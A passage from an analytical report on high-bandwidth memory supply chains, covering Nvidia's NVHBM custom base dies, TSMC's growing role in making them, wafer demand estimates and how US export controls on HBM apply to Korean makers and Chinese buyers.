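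Making base dies at Intel would change which government controls them more than it would change how concentrated production is. Intel runs its most advanced process, 18A, in Arizona. A blockade of Taiwan or an export decision in Taipei would not block base dies made there, and US export law would apply to them directly, without the foreign direct product rule.

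## HBM4E and Nvidia's NVHBM: base dies at 3 nanometres

HBM4E, the next generation of HBM, should ship in volume in 2027. It keeps HBM4's 2,048-bit interface and raises the speed to about 12 gigabits per second per pin, which gives roughly 3 terabytes per second per stack. Memory makers will sell a standard version that follows JEDEC's specification and custom versions in which the customer decides what the base die contains. Nvidia has designed its own custom base die and reportedly wants all three memory makers to use TSMC's process for it. If that happens, Samsung will depend on TSMC for part of its HBM too.

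### What Nvidia announced

On 26 August 2026 Nvidia announced NVHBM, a custom HBM whose base die contains Nvidia's own memory controller. Nvidia offers it through NVLink Fusion, a programme that lets other companies connect their own accelerators to Nvidia's networking and server racks. The first named partner is Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design subsidiary. Nvidia also said its future GPUs would use NVHBM technology, but did not say which GPU would be first.

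JEDEC's specification fixes the connection between a standard stack and the processor, so a processor can work with any maker's stacks, but the interface is very wide. With the controller in the base die, the link no longer has to be a JEDEC memory bus, and Nvidia replaced it with its own narrower, faster link. Nvidia has not published the width. If the link had half as many data wires as HBM4E, each wire would have to carry about 31 gigabits per second to reach the bandwidth Nvidia claims. Such speeds require very fast transistors in the base die.

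The table gives Nvidia's claims from the announcement and from a technical post by Nvidia.

| Measure | Claim against standard HBM4E | What it would amount to |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per stack | Up to 30% more | About 4 TB/s instead of 3 |
| HBM power | 15% less | Up to 15,000 more accelerators in a data centre that would otherwise hold 500,000 |
| Processor area available for computing | Up to 25% more | Depends on the processor |
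| Processor area for the PHY and supporting circuits | Up to 67% less | About 10 mm² freed per stack |

According to Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026), outsiders can check only the 67% figure, because it follows from the smaller number of pins. Nvidia measured the other gains against HBM4E, which is not yet in mass production, and did not disclose the baseline.

Nvidia's technical post gives the gain in computing area as 25% in one place and 30% in another, and even the lower figure looks generous. GUC, a Taiwanese chip-design company that works with TSMC, puts the processor's PHY for one HBM4E stack at 15 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup*. Eight PHYs would take up 120 square millimetres, or 14% of the largest die that a lithography machine can expose. Removing two thirds of that area would free 9% of the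 die. To reach 25%, Nvidia would have to count the controllers as well, or measure the gain against only the part of the die that does arithmetic.

The basic idea behind NVHBM dates back to at least December 2024, when Marvell, an American chip designer, announced it and named all three memory makers as collaborators. *NVHBM is not a memory revolution* (Weng, 2026) likewise treats NVHBM as an extension of existing custom HBM. Counterpoint Research argues that Nvidia's advantage is commercial, since it has a named customer and a complete server rack to sell alongside the memory. Five days after Nvidia announced NVHBM, the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek also joined NVLink Fusion, with $3.5 billion from Nvidia, and will offer the platform to its own customers. NVHBM could therefore be used in many accelerators that compete with Nvidia's GPUs.

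There is little sign so far of when Amazon will start using NVHBM. Counterpoint Research expects it to start with its Trainium4 accelerator. TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* points out that Nvidia's announcement commits Trainium4 to NVLink Fusion but does not confirm that it will use NVHBM.

### Who will make the dies

Counterpoint Research wrote on 31 August that the three memory makers would manufacture the base die to a single Nvidia design. Nvidia said it had designed and validated the technology with memory makers, but did not name a foundry.

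On 18 October the Seoul Economic Daily reported that Nvidia had asked Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to use TSMC's process for the base dies and 1c DRAM for the core dies. The newspaper said Samsung had agreed after an internal review and would use TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Samsung would keep making its own base dies for standard HBM and for other customers' custom designs. The newspaper relied on industry sources and did not report a signed contract. Reuters relayed the story in Business Standard's *Samsung to tap TSMC technology for Nvidia's custom memory chips* (2026).

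The two accounts are consistent if the memory makers supply the finished stacks and order the base dies from TSMC, as SK hynix does for HBM4. This is the more likely reading because SK hynix and Micron have no 3-nanometre logic process, so they could not make such a die themselves even if Nvidia let them.

Nvidia also has a practical reason to prefer one foundry. It promises customers a standard NVHBM that they can buy from several memory makers with less testing for each. Using a second foundry would require a second version of the die and another round of tests, because its design rules are different. In August 2025 the Korean newspaper Hankyung reported that Nvidia was taking over base-die design to weaken the bargaining power of both SK hynix and TSMC, and that it planned to diversify its sources (TrendForce, *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans 2027 HBM Logic Die Design*, 2025). If the October report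 is right, Nvidia has made the memory makers more interchangeable but TSMC harder to replace.

Only some of the plans for HBM4E come from the companies themselves:

| Memory maker | Standard HBM4E | Custom HBM4E for Nvidia | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | TSMC, 12 nm or possibly 3 nm | TSMC, 3 nm | Press reports and analysts' forecasts |
| Samsung | Own foundry, 4 nm | TSMC, 3 nm | Samsung has stated the first; the second is a press report |
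| Micron | TSMC | TSMC | Micron has confirmed the foundry, but no order for NVHBM |

Samsung's entry for standard HBM4E is based on a statement by Hwang Sang-jun, the company's head of memory development, in TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Eyes 2nm Base Die for HBM5, 1d DRAM HBM5E* (2026). The firmest news about an outside foundry is Micron's choice of TSMC, which Tom's Hardware also covers in *Micron teams up with TSMC to deliver HBM4E, targeted for 2027*. Micron announced the choice eleven months before Nvidia unveiled NVHBM, so the announcement does not show that Micron has agreed to build Nvidia's design.

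TSMC's choice of processes matches these reports. TSMC's *A Shared Commitment to Energy-Efficient AI* pairs N12 with HBM4, and N3P, an improved 3-nanometre process, with custom HBM4E. TSMC evidently expects the base-die business to last beyond one generation. Schilling's *HBM4E und HBM5* reports that in November 2026 TSMC gave more details of how it will make base dies for HBM4E and its successor, HBM5. TSMC also plans to use N3P base dies to help raise bandwidth in packages that, according to its roadmap, will hold 24 stacks of HBM5E by 2029 (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*).

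If, for illustration, NVHBM made up a third of Samsung's output, TSMC's share of HBM4E would rise from 68% to 79%, based on market shares in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC's share of NVHBM would be 100% until another foundry qualified.

### How the dependence changes

Other foundries, including GlobalFoundries and UMC, could make the transistors for a 12-nanometre base die, though they would need to add TSVs and pass a customer's tests. At 3 nanometres the only possible suppliers are TSMC, Samsung and Intel, because no other company makes logic chips that advanced in volume.

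The new base dies would also use the same production lines as processors. In its 2025 annual report, TSMC describes N3P as a process for mobile devices and high-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators. NVHBM would need about as many base-die wafers as HBM4, roughly 22,500 per million accelerators, but they would be 3-nanometre wafers.

The table estimates how much that adds for one million accelerators, each with two 3-nanometre processor dies of the largest printable size and eight stacks of NVHBM. The approximation used for HBM4 gives 59 of these processor dies per wafer, and the table assumes that 70% of them work. The yields for the base dies and stacks are the same as before.

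| Part | Good dies needed | Good dies per wafer | 3 nm wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies, 858 mm² | 2.0 million | 41 | about 48,000 |
| Base dies, 140.8 mm² | 9.03 million | 401 | about 22,500 |

The base dies would add nearly half to the accelerators' demand for 3-nanometre wafers, or about 60% assuming a 90% yield for the processor dies. By GUC's figure, the smaller PHY frees only about 10 square millimetres of processor area per stack, while each base die takes up about 141. Nvidia can still benefit, because a processor die cannot be larger than the area a lithography machine exposes at once, which makes the freed space valuable. But when wafers are scarce, making base dies leaves TSMC with fewer wafers for processors.

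Base dies also become harder to stockpile for the same reason. SK hynix can stockpile 12-nanometre dies without taking wafers from Nvidia's GPUs, but 3-nanometre dies would compete with those GPUs for wafers. According to an unnamed source in the Seoul Economic Daily's story, Samsung is assessing whether its own foundry could make NVHBM base dies if demand exceeds TSMC's capacity.

TSMC said in April 2026 that it was doubling the pace at which it adds capacity for its most advanced processes (TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026)). As the newest processors move to 2 nanometres, they should free capacity on the 3-nanometre lines, though perhaps not in time for the first NVHBM. One benefit of moving base dies to 3 nanometres would be that TSMC could eventually make them in its new Arizona fabs.

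NVHBM's private link may matter more than the number of foundries or wafers. An accelerator maker that cannot get SK hynix's HBM4 can test Samsung's or Micron's, because all three follow the same standard. A processor built only for NVHBM lacks the JEDEC interface and the controller that a standard stack needs. If NVHBM ran out, the processor's maker would have to redesign the processor to use even a slower standard part.

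This also makes Samsung less useful as a backup. If only TSMC's base-die deliveries stopped, production of accelerators with Samsung's HBM4 could continue, but production of those with NVHBM would stop once stocks ran out, whether the memory came from Samsung, SK hynix or Micron. Amazon could buy from all three memory makers and still depend on TSMC for the base die in every stack.

Tom's Hardware describes a simpler form of custom HBM, proposed by the chip-technology company Rambus, that adds custom logic or a cache to the base die but keeps the standard HBM4E interface. Buyers of that memory might be able to fall back on standard stacks and lose only the extra features. NVHBM itself could also have a second foundry, since the processor would need no change if another foundry's base die used the same link. Nvidia owns the design, so the memory makers would need its approval to make such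 a version.

### What a base die costs

The best-known estimate, from Herald Business, is that one TSMC base die for HBM4 costs as much as three to four core dies. The newspaper expects the cost gap to widen with HBM4E, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026).

Industry sources quoted by the Korean outlet Business Post, and cited by TrendForce, separately estimated that TSMC's dies could account for as much as 20% of SK hynix's total cost of producing HBM4. That is fairly consistent with Herald Business's ratio, which implies 20% to 25% of the cost of the chips alone, before stacking and testing. Both figures are press estimates, and neither TSMC nor SK hynix has published a price.

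Sources disagree about whether Samsung's base dies cost it less. Business Post expected Samsung's own foundry to give it a cost advantage over companies that pay TSMC's prices. Ahmad and colleagues, in SemiAnalysis' *ISSCC 2026 NVIDIA and Broadcom CPO*, write that Samsung's 4-nanometre base die costs more than either SK hynix's TSMC die or Micron's in-house one, even though Samsung's foundry can give its memory business a discount. SemiAnalysis' account is more convincing for HBM4 because it compares the processes the companies use. For NVHBM, Samsung would pay TSMC like everyone else and lose whatever advantage its foundry gives it.

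No comparable estimate exists for a 3-nanometre base die. As an illustration, if it cost three times as much as the 12-nanometre one, it would cost as much as 9 to 12 core dies and make up 43% to 50% of the chip cost of a 12-high stack. TSMC would then receive a large part of what customers pay for memory. Memory makers would have a much stronger reason to look for another foundry, and buyers who do not need a controller in the base die would have a reason to stay with the standard part.

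### Standard HBM4E and competing foundries

Much of the HBM4E that ships in 2027 may not need a 3-nanometre base die. TrendForce forecast that Nvidia would use standard HBM4E from SK hynix, with base dies made on TSMC's 12-nanometre process, in the first half of 2027, then move to custom versions with 3-nanometre base dies from the second half through 2028. A Korea Financial Times report that TrendForce relayed in December 2025 describes a similar split in SK hynix's products, with 12 nanometres for mainstream servers and 3 nanometres for Nvidia's best GPUs and Google's TPUs. According to Tom's Hardware, standard HBM4E can probably reuse HBM4 base dies, though some memory makers may choose a newer process.

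TSMC's figures make that plausible. It claims that a base die made on N3P is twice as efficient as one made on a DRAM process, and that one made on N12 is 1.5 times as efficient. Going from N12 to N3P therefore improves efficiency by only a third, and lowers the operating voltage from 0.8 to 0.75 volts. A standard die also has no use for the space N3P saves. The gain may justify a much more expensive process for the fastest products, but probably not for the rest.

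An industry insider gave the Korean newspaper Chosun Daily a different account, saying that memory makers were considering several processes for HBM4E but that 3 nanometres would dominate (TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs TSMC 3nm for HBM4E Logic Dies* (2026)). The insider was describing dies made to customers' specifications, so the disagreement may be mostly about how much HBM4E will be custom, which will largely depend on Nvidia's orders. Taiwan's Commercial Times, which first reported Nvidia's 3-nanometre base die, mentioned only small trial batches in the second half of 2027 (TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Eyes Small-Scale HBM Base Die Production in 2027* (2025)). On that schedule, heavy dependence on 3-nanometre base dies is unlikely before 2028.

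By then Samsung may be a stronger competitor. It plans to make HBM5 base dies on its own 2-nanometre process and expects them to raise speed by more than 50% (Song, *SamsungElectronics Applies 2-Nanometer Process to HBM5*, 2026). Mass production should start around 2028 (TrendForce, *Samsung Unveils Memory Roadmap at SEMICON*, 2026). Samsung told investors in July 2026 that demand for HBM base dies had helped its foundry's revenue, and every NVHBM die it buys from TSMC is one its own foundry could have sold. Intel also wants to make base dies, and Business Post suggests that Samsung and Micron might consider it too if it can supply SK hynix at a competitive price and yield.

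A good base die from Samsung or Intel would help buyers of standard HBM as soon as it passed their tests, but buyers of NVHBM would benefit only if Nvidia paid to adapt its design to the other foundry's process. Nvidia would probably pay for this if TSMC ran short of wafers and Samsung had some to spare. It has less reason to do so as insurance against a crisis in Taiwan, because the same crisis would stop production of most of its processors. Amazon or another customer that had its processors made and packaged outside Taiwan would gain more from a second foundry, but Nvidia would still decide whether to adapt the design.

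## The US rule on HBM exports of December 2024

None of the three HBM makers can sell an HBM4 stack to a Chinese company without a US licence, even if every factory involved is in South Korea or Taiwan. The requirement dates from December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule on advanced chips and the machines that make them. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that Chinese accelerators relied on imported HBM, so restricting the memory would slow China's attempts to make its own advanced AI chips.

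The rule adds finished HBM to the list of goods that need an export licence. It also restricts Chinese production of HBM by widening the legal definition of the advanced memory chips whose makers cannot freely buy US equipment. Making the base die on a logic process has little effect on the restriction on finished HBM, but it subjects a Chinese HBM4 maker to more of the restrictions on production.

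### Bandwidth per square millimetre

The Commerce Control List is the US catalogue of goods that may need an export licence. Its entry 3A090 already covered AI processors, in paragraphs a and b. The rule added paragraph c, usually written 3A090.c, for HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (gigabytes per second) ÷ area (square millimetres)

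The area is that of the package or stack, as the law firm Covington also explains in *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). If a stack is inside a package, the exporter must use the packaged device's bandwidth and the package's area.

The bureau chose density because a limit on total bandwidth would be easy to avoid. If the limit were 1,000 gigabytes per second per stack, a seller could replace one fast stack with two, each with half the size and half the bandwidth. The actual rule still covers the smaller stacks because their density is the same.

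The table applies the formula to three generations. The HBM2 row uses 2 gigabits per second per pin and the size of SK hynix's early HBM2 stacks, 7.75 by 11.87 millimetres. Micron advertises more than 1.2 terabytes per second for HBM3E, and its HBM4 exceeds 2.8 terabytes per second. The HBM3E and HBM4 rows all use the area of SK hynix's HBM4, 140.8 square millimetres. That is probably too large for HBM3E, so its real density is probably higher than shown.

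| Stack | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Area at which density would fall to 2 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | 128 |
| HBM3E, Micron | 1,200 | 140.8 | 8.5 | 600 |
| HBM4, JEDEC standard | 2,048 | 140.8 | 14.5 | 1,024 |
| HBM4, Micron | 2,800 | 140.8 | 19.9 | 1,400 |

All of these stacks need a licence. The bureau wrote in 2024 that "All HBM stacks currently in production exceed this threshold." Memory makers also cannot get around the limit by selling a slower HBM4 in China, because a stack of this size would have to run at no more than 282 gigabytes per second (1.1 gigabits per second per pin), less than a seventh of the standard speed.

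HBM2 is much closer to the threshold. If its bandwidth of 256 gigabytes per second were spread over the footprint of an HBM4 stack, the density would be 1.8 and the stack would not need a licence. Read literally, the rule would also let an exporter lower the density by using a larger package, because the calculation uses the package's area. An HBM2 stack would have a density of 1.8 in a package 12 millimetres on each side, while standard HBM4 would need a package more than 32 millimetres on each side to fall below the threshold. The bureau would probably treat a package made for this purpose as evasion, but the formula does not rule it out.

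The entry applies to any DRAM above the limit, whether or not it follows JEDEC's HBM standards. It therefore covers Nvidia's NVHBM, even though that memory uses a private link to the processor. At about 4 terabytes per second on a footprint like HBM4's, NVHBM would have a bandwidth density of about 28 gigabytes per second per square millimeter.

### How the rule reaches factories in South Korea

The foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to some goods made abroad, has several versions. The one for advanced computing covers HBM.

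A Korean HBM stack comes under US law if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product or has a "major component" that is. A single essential machine can be a major component. In explaining a companion rule on chipmaking equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that US tools are so common in chip factories that any integrated circuit can be presumed to have involved at least one. The bureau also counts assembly, testing and packaging as production, so a Korean company that wanted to show its HBM was outside US jurisdiction would have to account for the machines used at each stage of production.

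Only some sales of stacks under US jurisdiction need a licence. A seller needs one to ship to China, Macau or any other country in Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. It also needs one, wherever the memory is going, if it knows that the buyer is headquartered in one of those places or has a parent company that is. SK hynix can therefore send HBM4 to TSMC in Taiwan without a licence, but not to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

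The bureau reviews applications to supply Chinese companies under a presumption of denial, and applications to supply foreign companies' plants in China under a presumption of approval.

The rule leaves the South Korean government little say. For some chipmaking equipment, the bureau waived the US licence requirement for exports from countries with equivalent controls. It described no such waiver for HBM, so South Korea could not replace the US requirement with a milder one.

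The rule also applies to finished stacks regardless of who makes the base die. It covers Samsung's HBM4, which contains no Taiwanese chip, in the same way as SK hynix's. The United States already claimed control over sales to China of stacks made entirely in Korea, so it did not gain that control when base dies moved to TSMC, and moving them to Intel would add little.

### The exception for slower memory

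A licence exception lets some HBM go to China without an individual licence, but only if its bandwidth density is below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM2 stack of 92 square millimetres meets this limit up to about 304 gigabytes per second. A stack with HBM4's footprint would meet it only up to 465 gigabytes per second, or 23% of HBM4's standard bandwidth. In practice the exception covers HBM2 and similar memory, which a Chinese company might use in a network chip or an older processor.

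The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or in a country on a list of close partners that includes South Korea, and it cannot have a Chinese parent. The company that designed the final chip must buy the memory directly, not through a distributor, and the exporter must ship it straight to the plant that will package it with the processor. Shipments for packaging at a facility in China that also produces advanced chips are excluded.

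What happens next depends on who owns the packaging plant:

| Owner of the packaging plant | What the companies must do |
|---|---|
| A company from the United States or a listed partner country | The plant confirms in writing to the chips' producer that it packaged the HBM and sent it to the named designer |
| Any other company | The plant returns the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the HBM units before sending them on to the buyer |

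The finished chip generally has to stay below the performance limits for AI processors in entry 3A090, so nobody can use the exception to supply memory for a powerful accelerator.

If the exporter's count is off by more than 1%, it must resolve the discrepancy before shipping anything further to that designer or plant. If it cannot, it must report the matter to the bureau within 60 days. On an order of 100,000 stacks, up to 1,000 could disappear without triggering this requirement, enough for 125 accelerators with eight stacks each. Such a loss would not matter much because the exception covers only slow memory, but the same tolerance would be a bigger problem if applied to HBM4.

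A separate temporary licence allows non-Chinese companies to send HBM to plants in China for assembly and testing when the final user is elsewhere. The 2024 rule set it to expire on 31 December 2026.

### A base die shipped on its own

A base die without any memory on it is probably not HBM under entry 3A090.c. It stores no data, and the density formula is defined for a package or stack of memory. The entry's heading covers "integrated circuits" but does not mention parts for them, whereas the entry for chipmaking machines also covers components and accessories "specially designed" for those machines. The bureau could have used that standard phrase to control base dies as parts of HBM, but it did not.

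A technical note describes something very like a base die, but only when it is joined to memory. The entry includes HBM permanently attached to a logic chip "designed as a control interface and incorporating a physical layer (PHY) function". Without these words, a seller could argue that a stack with a logic base die was a processor and memory in one package, which the entry exempts. That argument would have been weak for HBM3E, whose base die is made with a DRAM process, but more tempting for HBM4.

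NVHBM's custom base die contains a memory controller, which is clearly a control interface. A base die that also performed calculations for an AI model would be harder to classify, because the exemption depends on whether processing is the package's "dominant function". To claim the exemption, the seller would have to argue that a product bought mainly to store and deliver data was really a processor. The bureau could reasonably reject that argument, but the rule contains no numerical test for dominance.

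TSMC would probably not violate 3A090.c by shipping bare HBM4 base dies to a Chinese memory maker, although separate controls on foundry orders could still stop the sale. However, the rule requires a licence to send China the technology for developing or producing HBM above the density limit. That technology may include base-die designs and the instructions for assembling a stack.

Core dies raise a similar problem. A single unpackaged core die is neither a stack nor a package, so it is unclear how an exporter should calculate its density or whether the entry applies to it.

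### Memory packaged with a processor

3A090.c does not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor, provided that processing is the dominant function of the combined chip. The processor's performance then determines whether the product needs a licence. The bureau considered the existing limits on processors "sufficient to address the export control concerns" about the memory inside.

Those limits use total processing performance, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 4,800, which is enough to be controlled. Some chips that score at least 1,600 are also covered, depending on their performance per square millimetre. A chip that scores below 1,600, or 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, is outside paragraphs a and b no matter how much HBM is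 attached to it.

A company outside China can therefore get around the rule by packaging restricted HBM with a cheap processor and legally exporting the result as a weak processor, leaving the buyer to remove the memory. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* reports that smugglers have used this method to bring HBM from South Korea into China. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis had described a similar route for Samsung's older HBM2E.

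The "dominant function" test does little to prevent this, because it treats a cheap processor like any other. A limit on memory bandwidth relative to processing performance would work better, because a chip with four stacks of HBM3E and hardly any computing power has no plausible use for so much bandwidth. The limit would have to exempt legitimate products that need fast memory but little arithmetic, including some network chips.

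Detaching memory stacks for reuse is also less practical with HBM4 than with older memory. Someone has to detach a stack with more than 16,000 micro-bumps, clean and test it, and mount it again, and some stacks will be ruined in the process. The buyer also needs a processor with the 2,048-bit interface that HBM4 requires, and a stack of NVHBM would be useless to anyone without Nvidia's link.

### What counts as an advanced chip factory

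Restrictions on finished HBM would achieve less if China could easily make its own. The rule therefore also changed the definition of an "advanced-node integrated circuit", the legal term for chips that the United States tries to keep from being made in China.

A logic chip meets the definition if its process is of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, or if it uses non-planar transistors. A planar transistor carries current through a flat channel. In the non-planar transistors that foundries introduced at around 16 nanometres, the channel is a raised fin with the control electrode wrapped around it. TSMC's 12-nanometre process meets both criteria. Flash memory meets the definition if it has 128 or more layers.

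For DRAM, the bureau has changed the criteria twice since October 2022. A chip has to meet only one of those in force:

| Criterion for DRAM | October 2022 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch, a measure of how closely features are spaced | 18 nm or less | Dropped | – |
| Area of a memory cell | – | Below 0.0019 µm² | Below 0.0026 µm² |
| Memory density | – | Above 0.288 Gb/mm² | Above 0.20 Gb/mm² |
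| TSVs per die | – | – | More than 3,000 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the half-pitch criterion because Chinese factories could improve their memory without meeting it, by designing more compact cells or stacking chips. The bureau took its first replacement figures from an industry roadmap, but acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that the roadmap described a theoretical 18-nanometre chip. Real chips of that generation had larger cells and lower density, so the figures missed factories the bureau had meant to restrict. To cover more factories, it raised the limit on cell size and lowered the one on density. It also added the TSV criterion.

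Memory density is the capacity of a package or stack divided by its footprint, so stacking dies raises it. Micron's 12-high HBM3E holds 36 gigabytes (288 gigabits) on a footprint of 140.8 square millimetres. Its density is therefore 2.05 gigabits per square millimetre, ten times the limit. Measured alone on the same area, one of its 24-gigabit core dies would reach only 0.17 and escape the density criterion. The TSV criterion helps to catch such dies, because ordinary DRAM has few or no TSVs, whereas SK hynix lists more than 20,000 for its HBM4. If that is the number in each die, it is nearly seven times the TSV limit.

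### Restrictions on a Chinese HBM4 stack

The definition restricts what companies can supply to a Chinese factory, but does not by itself restrict the sale of finished chips. Exporters need a licence to send US-controlled goods to a facility in China that they know produces advanced-node chips, and the rules limit the help US citizens and companies can give such a facility. In January 2025 the bureau extended its rules on foreign-made chipmaking equipment to all facilities producing advanced logic or DRAM, including those not on its list of restricted companies.

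Up to HBM3E, a Chinese company could make the base die and core dies on the same kind of DRAM process, and mainly had to deal with the restrictions on memory factories. A Chinese HBM4 with a foundry-made base die would come under the definition in several places:

| Stage | Criterion it meets |
|---|---|
| Base die on a 14 nm or 12 nm logic process | Logic node and non-planar transistors |
| Core dies | TSVs per die, and cell area if the process is advanced enough |
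| Finished stack | Memory density |

The base die and core dies would normally come from different companies, so the controls would affect two sets of suppliers, machines and spare parts. The plant that joins the dies may count as a third advanced facility, because the bureau treats packaging as part of production when it applies the foreign direct product rule. Putting several steps on one site does not avoid the controls, because exporters must treat two physically connected buildings as advanced if either produces advanced chips, unless they can show otherwise.

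A supplier also needs a licence to provide US-controlled chip-design software if it knows the customer will use it for an advanced-node chip to be made in China. A Chinese engineer designing a 12-nanometre base die would face this restriction before manufacturing began. A base die on an older planar process, such as 28 nanometres, would not meet the logic criterion, but the core dies and finished stack would still meet the memory criteria.

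The December 2024 rule also covered machines for making TSVs, which both the base die and the core dies need. It controls etching equipment that can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute, with depth varying by no more than 2% across the wafer. It also controls machines that remove silicon from the back of a wafer to expose the finished TSVs. These are specifications for mass-production equipment. A slower or less even machine would fall outside these two entries but could still make TSVs, with lower output and probably a lower yield.

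### Stockpiles and shortages

Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stocking up on Samsung's HBM because they expected US restrictions, and that China had accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but buyers had a little more time because sellers did not have to comply with the HBM licence requirement until 31 December.

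SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that the stockpile had reached 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators at eight stacks each. The estimate comes from supply-chain research, and neither Samsung nor Huawei has confirmed it. If it is roughly right, the rule could have had little effect on Chinese accelerator production in its first months. By September 2025 SemiAnalysis had concluded that HBM was the bottleneck in Huawei's production, as one would expect if the stockpile was running down and nothing of comparable size was replacing it.

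The smuggling is further evidence that the rule has made HBM scarce in China. Buyers who get HBM this way also pay for an unwanted processor, packaging, and the stacks that break during removal. They would be unlikely to do this if they could buy HBM at the normal price. How much extra they pay is unknown, and they would pay some of it even without the rule, because HBM has been scarce everywhere.

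A stockpile also becomes less useful with each new generation of HBM. The memory that Chinese companies bought in 2024 was HBM3E at best and mostly older. It can supply existing chip designs, but stocks from before the rule contain no HBM4, because nobody was selling it then.

### Licences and amendments since 2024

In August 2025 Reuters, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted the HBM controls eased as part of a trade deal. The fact that they prioritized HBM over finished accelerators suggests that they saw it as harder to replace at home.

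The United States has since eased its export controls on some accelerators, but apparently not on HBM sold separately. On 15 January 2026 the bureau replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some processors bound for China. According to the legal news service JD Supra, the change applies to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This covers Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and the US government takes a 25% fee on the sales.

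The bandwidth limit allows five HBM3E stacks at 1,200 gigabytes per second each, or three standard HBM4 stacks. Chinese customers can therefore legally obtain recent HBM inside an approved American accelerator, but Huawei still cannot buy the same stacks for its own processors. This fits the bureau's stated purpose in 2024, which was to slow the development of Chinese accelerators rather than to keep all HBM out of China.

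These licences carry conditions, set out in the Federal Register (2026). Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the seller's shipments to US customers. The exporter must also certify that the order will not divert foundry capacity from chips for US users. That condition could become harder to meet as base dies move to 3 nanometres and compete with processors for wafers.

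The latest change came on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this control excludes 3A090.c. The exclusion makes sense because a data centre rents out computing power and has no use for loose memory stacks. The bureau also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which is the basis of its authority over Korean HBM.

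The November rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which the bureau regards as likely routes for diversion to China. The paragraph it amended has excluded HBM since December 2024. Unless the new text changes that, a seller can send loose HBM to a packaging plant in Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, as long as the seller does not know of a Chinese owner or destination. The plant could then combine the memory with a weak processor and export the combined product to China under the rules for processors.

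Morrison Foerster expects Congress to scrutinize closely how the administration handles chip diversion. For now, the density limit, the exception and the definition of advanced DRAM are Commerce Department regulations. The department could tighten them, trade them away or add base dies to entry 3A090.c without a vote in Congress.

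## Could a Chinese memory maker order base dies from TSMC?

CXMT would not need a Chinese factory for its HBM4 base die if it could buy the die from TSMC, as SK hynix does. In *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zakaria (2025) writes that US export controls probably would not apply to such an order, but that TSMC might refuse it because of geopolitical tensions. Zakaria cites conversations with experts for the possible refusal but does not explain why the controls would not apply.

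Under a January 2025 US rule for foundries, TSMC would need a licence to deliver the most obvious order, a 12-nanometre base die that CXMT designs itself and stacks in China. The claim that TSMC could supply a Chinese memory maker without a licence is therefore wrong for that order. It is stronger for a die that another company designs, or for one made on an older process.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

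The rule was written because foundries often cannot tell what a customer's chip is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that contracts can forbid a foundry to examine the design file, which may not reveal the chip's performance anyway. A customer could also order modest dies and hire another company to combine several of them into a powerful package. Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but some chips with fewer transistors were still fast enough to need a licence. The bureau therefore turned to the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, which are easier to verify.

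The rule covers logic chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, the bureau presumes it is a data-centre AI processor under entry 3A090.a. The customer's assurance alone is not enough to overcome this presumption. The presumption also brings Taiwanese chips under US law, because the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing covers AI processors made with US tools.

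The rule as originally published required a licence for every destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security later corrected the requirement, but this does not affect CXMT, because AI processors have needed a licence for China since October 2022.

A foundry can overcome the presumption if one of three companies vouches for the chip:

| Who vouches | What it must state | Condition |
|---|---|---|
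| The designer | The chip's computing performance is below the limits in 3A090.a | The bureau has approved the designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorized" |
| The foundry | The finished package has fewer transistors than the limit | The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo |
| A packaging company | The same | The company packages the chip and is on the bureau's approved list |

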